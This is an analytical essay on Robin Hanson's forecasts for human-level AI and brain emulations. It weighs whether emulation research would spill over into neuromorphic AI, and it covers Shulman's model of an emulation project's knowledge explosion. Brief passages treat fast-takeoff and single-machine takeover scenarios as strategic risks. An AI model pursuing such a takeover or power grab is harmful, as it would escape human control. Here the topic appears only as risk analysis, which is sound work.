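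Hanson prefers to judge AI progress by the share of the world's income that goes to AI, rather than by impressive demonstrations. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls reading about new AI programs in 1983 and leaving graduate school to work in the field because he thought human-level AI must be near. He says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. Writing when the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he said that AI's share of world income had long been very low and was rising very slowly. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150, and he was "pretty sure" it would not come within 30 years. He also guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

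By late 2026 the share was still low but rising quickly. Fortune reported in November, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, that the company's quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Four such quarters would amount to less than 0.1% of the world's annual income. Revenue growth had slowed to 47% from the previous quarter, but that pace would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Nobody knows how long such growth can last, but Hanson's own measure no longer gives him much reason to expect a wait of more than a century.

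Hanson has a better case on the wider economy. He expects that once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker, the economy could double every few months, and nothing like that has happened. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the years to 2030. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, against usual forecasts of about 2%. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* likewise includes AI's continuing trouble with running a business in the year's evidence. Much of the gap between AI's ability and its economic effect could come from how slowly firms reorganise, so the gap is weaker evidence that the technology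 itself is a century away.

### His bets and latest statements

Hanson has put money on some of these views. He bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. In September 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave him a 1% chance of winning. He also has a bet with the forecaster Matthew Barnett, which, unlike the 80% claim of 2019, is about whether ems will arrive before de novo AI that matches humans in general ability. Barnett posted the question on Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3% chance.

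Neither the language models nor the long odds seem to have changed Hanson's mind about foom, a fast AI takeoff. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that in a 2023 interview Hanson gave a less than 1% chance of a takeoff that ends the world.

His expectations about dates have changed for a different reason. He now worries that a falling population could stop innovation for a long time. The topics listed for his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, include human-level AI within the next 60 to 90 years and an innovation pause of several centuries. In a blog post from about 2025, he wrote that transformative AI would probably come eventually, but perhaps not before such a pause.

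By 2026 Hanson was less sure that ems would come first. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded about ten years after the book, he says that an em is "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get". He still sees a "substantial chance" that ems will be the first human-level AI, though he gives no figure beyond repeating that the scenario has at least a 1% chance. He has come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the age of em will arrive later than he had hoped. He blames the delay on a failure of cultural evolution, which he thinks will cause our civilisation to peak and decline, rather than on competition from language models.

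Such a pause would delay brain scanners and cell models as well as de novo AI, so it would not by itself make ems more likely to come first. It could do so only if the pause began before de novo AI reached human level and emulation caught up after innovation resumed.

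## Would emulation research produce brain-inspired AI first?

Hanson's forecast treats ems and other AI as two separate lines of work. The spillover worry is that one would feed the other. It has three premises:

1. People working towards emulation will learn how the brain computes before any emulation works.
2. That partial knowledge will be enough for somebody to build general AI.
3. The resulting AI will be more dangerous than an emulation or a carefully designed system.

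### How the worry developed

Many people concerned with AI safety at first viewed emulation favourably. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer start for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. One advantage Salamon mentions is that knowledge of human psychology could help in choosing whom to emulate.

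Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit tentatively concluded that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, even though their report put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first. The Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the report, which LessWrong users quote and dispute in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. According to the report, neuromorphic AI was likely to come before emulation, but the deciding consideration was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner. The conclusion could therefore hold even if the worry about brain-inspired AI turned out to be wrong.

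The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls two technologies coupled when speeding up one tends to speed up the other. If emulation and neuromorphic AI are coupled, someone who prefers ems to every other kind of AI can still have good reason not to fund emulation research.

The Effective Altruism Forum post that calls such research net harmful defines a "partial brain emulation" as anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of one neuron. It argues that if partial emulations are weak, the field is still far from copying a person, and if they are powerful, AI companies will take them. One well-funded project could in principle do everything in secret, but the author doubts that it could avoid leaks for so long. The author objects to research that sets out to copy a mind, but thinks ordinary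 neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce anything dangerous soon, and admits to not being an expert in the field.

### What cell models would reveal

In his 2019 and 2020 posts in *Our Future*, Hanson argues that the age of em will happen and that artificial brains are feasible, but he does not mention brain-inspired AI. Readers therefore have to infer his answers to the worry from arguments he made for other purposes.

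The obvious reply to the first premise, from Hanson's position, is that cell models describe only individual cells. Researchers could know how every type of neuron responds to its inputs and still have no idea how billions of them produce a plan or a sentence.

Most of the data in an emulation would be of little use to an AI company. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the brain has 170 trillion synapses and allows about 100 bits for each, so one person's scan would take up roughly two petabytes, nearly all of it specific to that person. The rules in the cell models would be far more compact and useful.

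An emulation would need to form new memories to be a useful worker, so Hanson's cell models have to describe how synapses change with experience. Anyone who completed these models would have the brain's local learning rules, even without understanding what the brain as a whole does with them. Hanson's answer therefore works for the brain's higher organisation but is weak for its learning rules, which are probably what an AI developer would want most.

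In *Emulations Go Foom*, his 2008 post on competing emulation projects, Hanson expects engineers to try many ways of simplifying an emulation while checking that it stays sane. He thinks they would easily find efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude. Each successful simplification would also show them that some detail of the brain does not matter for thought, and after enough of these they would know a good deal about what does. Hanson places this work after the first emulation, but teams short of computing power would have good reason to start earlier.

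The forum post adds that if researchers use machine learning to fill gaps in the data, training an emulation until it performs well, they may replace missing human mechanisms with others that merely work. The author imagines a system that behaves like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts away as its inhuman learning rules take effect, which would make it a capable AI but a failed copy.

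### Whether part of a brain would be useful

In his 2019 post, Hanson calls ems "an all-or-nothing tech" while explaining why they would replace human workers quickly. They substitute closely for humans and can run on much better hardware. The phrase also looks like a direct answer to the second premise, but the claim that 60% of an em would have no value is a natural inference from it, not something he says there.

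His view that brain software is tangled and hard to divide supports his reply better. If so, a copied piece of cortex might be useless on its own, much as a page from the middle of a large program would not run. Partial emulations would then be hard to sell as products, and he could add that a nearly complete copy might go mad.

But AI developers can take a principle from the brain and build the rest themselves without copying a piece of it, as the designers of convolutional networks did with the visual cortex. A tangled brain makes such principles harder to discover, but developers can still use them once somebody has found them.

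One participant in the LessWrong discussion raised a different objection to the workshop report, arguing that a good model of a neuron leaves researchers about as far from neuromorphic AI as a transistor leaves them from ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence, while nobody had done the same for transistors, and that the brain is a working example of how to put neurons together. Some of the brain's subsystems are also simpler than the whole, so researchers could simulate them sooner.

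The reply is right that the brain provides a working example of how to use neurons, but developers would need to know more than how the parts work to follow it. A human brain depends on its initial wiring, its chemical signals and years of experience in a body, and a developer who knew only the learning rules would have to find substitutes for all of these. The limited expert opinion available leans toward Hanson's view. One researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied such risks, reported that colleagues who knew the most neurobiology thought it hardest to get AI from a partial emulation, while those who knew the least thought it easiest.

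### Whether brain-inspired AI would be more dangerous

Hanson has answered the third premise more directly, though he was discussing AI in general. He thinks trouble would come gradually and visibly. In the 2019 post, he argues that if no single team is going to invent AGI, people worried about AI can reasonably wait for clearer signs of problems. In his interview with AI Impacts the same year, he said he expected concrete signs before it was too late, and that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. In 2008, when Yudkowsky joked that a slow enough foom looks just like an investment opportunity, Hanson agreed and said that most fooms might therefore be slow and need no special safety work. He said that anyone who thought a particular foom was an exception had to give reasons.

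This reply addresses the fear that one machine will suddenly take over, but the spillover worry doesn't depend on a sudden takeover. Many firms could release neuromorphic systems over 20 years, each a little more capable than the last, and still not know how to give them human motives. Gradual progress gives people more chances to notice the problem, but that helps only if they can solve it or are willing to stop.

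In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) wants scientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before they understand the learning algorithms in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He expects to find the source of innate drives such as compassion in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If scientists understand the learning algorithms first, people could be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI with no idea how to make them care about anyone. He says almost all the best researchers with a talent for AI are working on the learning algorithms. On this view, mapping the wiring of the whole brain could improve safety, because the maps would include the neglected regions.

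Byrnes's argument implies that whether the premise holds depends on the AI's drives. Brain-inspired AI with something like human social drives might be safer than a language model, but the same learning algorithms with a crude reward could be considerably worse. Hanson's readers also raised a doubt about ems. In an addition to his December 2011 post, *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, he notes that competition may make people's descendants differ from them, and that ems would speed this up. An em starts with human values, but after thousands of rounds of copying and selection, its successors might not have them.

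### Which technology matures last

An emulation needs fast computers, scanners and cell models, which probably won't all be ready at the same time. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains Bostrom's argument that the order in which they become ready affects how much warning people get before emulations arrive. Hanson makes a related argument in *Bad Emulation Advance* and draws a conclusion from it about what governments should fund.

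If computers are the last technology to be ready, the first ems will be slow or very expensive, and they will take over more jobs as computing gets cheaper. If scanners are last, copies of the first few people scanned may fill most of the jobs before a hundredth person is scanned. Progress on cell models is the hardest to predict. A burst of insight could suddenly complete them when scans and cheap computers were already available, and Hanson thinks the result could be disruptive inequality in both economic and military power. He therefore complained that DARPA, the American military's research agency, was funding "exactly the wrong research" when it backed special computing hardware.

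(A single burst of insight that upsets the balance of power is close to the kind of event Hanson considers very unlikely for de novo AI. The cases do differ, because a cell-model breakthrough would unlock an existing design, the brain, instead of producing a new one. But it means that his general case for small steps cannot by itself rule out a sudden arrival of ems.)

Shulman's contribution to the 2008 debate shows why the amount of hardware matters so much. He supposed that the first project with affordable ems would set them to work on improving emulation. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about emulation, in researcher-years, *h* the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

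d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

More knowledge lets each em run on less hardware, so the same hardware holds more researchers, who produce knowledge faster. Whether this growth becomes explosive depends on how *e* grows with *s*. If *e* is proportional to *s*ᵃ, each doubling of knowledge takes 2¹⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. With *a* = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With *a* = ½, each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and with *a* = 2, each takes half as long, so growth is explosive.

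Shulman thought steady doubling would be an unlikely coincidence and that a large enough *h* would cause an explosion. In this simple version, ten times the hardware makes every doubling ten times faster, but it cannot turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. The extra hardware could still help a project make a lot of progress in its first few months. Shulman expected a government to seize any such project and give it a large share of the nation's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies. That spare capacity would not exist if computers were the last technology to mature.

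Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. Selling ems would make a firm rich, he argued, but rich firms have no special advantage in finding new ways to get richer, and others could invest in research too. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would get its researchers "wholesale". Hanson answered that an em working in the firm's own laboratory costs whatever the firm could have earned by renting it out. That is correct if the firm would otherwise rent it out. But in Shulman's scenario, the project keeps its ems to itself because selling them might reveal its method, so rivals could not hire comparable workers at any price. The disagreement is about whether a firm would choose secrecy over sales, and Hanson expected the revenue from selling to be irresistible.

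In the 2011 post, Hanson favoured speeding up cell models most and scanning to a lesser degree, and weakly preferred delaying computers. He gave less weight to some of the arguments because he considered a sudden takeover by one machine "pretty unlikely". For anyone who accepts the spillover worry, this ranking is nearly backwards, because cell models contain the transferable knowledge, while a scan is mostly about one person. Even the forum post allows that mapping the brain's wiring might do more good than harm if nobody tries to reverse engineer its learning algorithms.

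The table combines Hanson's account of how ems would arrive with what each order would mean for neuromorphic AI, which is an inference.

| Last to mature | Arrival of ems | Position of neuromorphic AI developers beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Gradual, as costs fall | They have cell models and scans for years, but little computing power |
| Scanners | A few people's copies may fill most jobs | They have cell models and fast computers, but no complete human wiring |
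| Cell models | Possibly very sudden | They have scans and fast computers, but lack the learning rules until emulators have them too |

The order that makes ems arrive gradually also seems to give neuromorphic AI more time. Suppose developers find a simplified design that keeps the brain's general abilities, loses the individual person, and needs a thousandth of the computing power of an em. If the price of computing halves every two years, they can afford to run it about 20 years before anybody can afford an em, because a thousandfold fall in price takes about ten halvings. Hanson thought engineers would easily find savings at least that large.

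Hanson could reply that engineers need a working emulation to test their shortcuts on. That is a real obstacle for an emulation company, which has to know that the copy is still sane and still the same person. An AI company only has to test whether its system does the job. Scarce computing would slow both companies, but the emulation company more.

Hanson's preferred order reduces the risk of a sudden leap in power by whoever gets ems first, but it probably increases the risk from neuromorphic AI. The order is sensible if the sudden leap is the main risk, but the case for hurrying cell models is much weaker if neuromorphic AI is. He would then need a better argument that partial knowledge of the brain is useless.

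### What AI has taken from neuroscience

Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine, the perceptron, from such units. DeepMind's Atari-playing program, published in 2015, learned partly by replaying stored experiences, which has a parallel in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

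The largest recent advances in AI were much less inspired by the brain. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends exact error signals backwards through a network, and most neuroscientists doubt that the brain does this in the same form. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from research on machine translation.

The ideas AI borrowed from brain research came from ordinary laboratory neuroscience and psychology, many of them decades before anyone tried to emulate a brain. Large simulation projects have contributed little. Switzerland's Blue Brain Project began in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project, whose stated aims included brain-inspired computing and robots, ran from 2013 to 2023. Neither produced a method that today's leading AI systems depend on. The nearest thing to spillover is probably a family of small "liquid" networks that MIT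 researchers based partly on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but these have been far less influential than transformers.

This record is good evidence that AI didn't need emulation research. It is weaker evidence about what successful emulation research would do. The worry was always about a field that had solved a large part of the emulation problem, and none of these projects came close to emulating even a worm.

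The debate has also changed since 2011, when workshop participants could still ask which kind of machine intelligence would come first. The page for Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes earlier concerns that the neuroscience behind emulation might boost AGI without helping safety, on which no consensus developed. By then many people expected AGI sooner, which gave them a new reason to consider emulation. If dangerous AI is coming soon anyway, emulation research can do less additional harm, but it also has less time to help.

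The forum post, written after the 2025 report, still argues that partial knowledge of the brain would speed up AI. It makes an exception for cases where somebody else has already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms, since emulation research would then have little new to reveal. Large language models do not meet that condition because they reached their abilities by other means, so whatever the brain does differently could still be discovered.

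Some neuroscientists hope for new AI designs that draw on neuroscience. They point out that the brain handles language and reasoning in largely separate systems, while current AI does most of its reasoning through language. People also learn from far less data, since a child becomes fluent after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words, while developers train language models on trillions. If researchers learned from cell models how synapses make that possible, AI companies would have the computers and money to use the discovery at once, probably long before anyone could scan a whole human brain.
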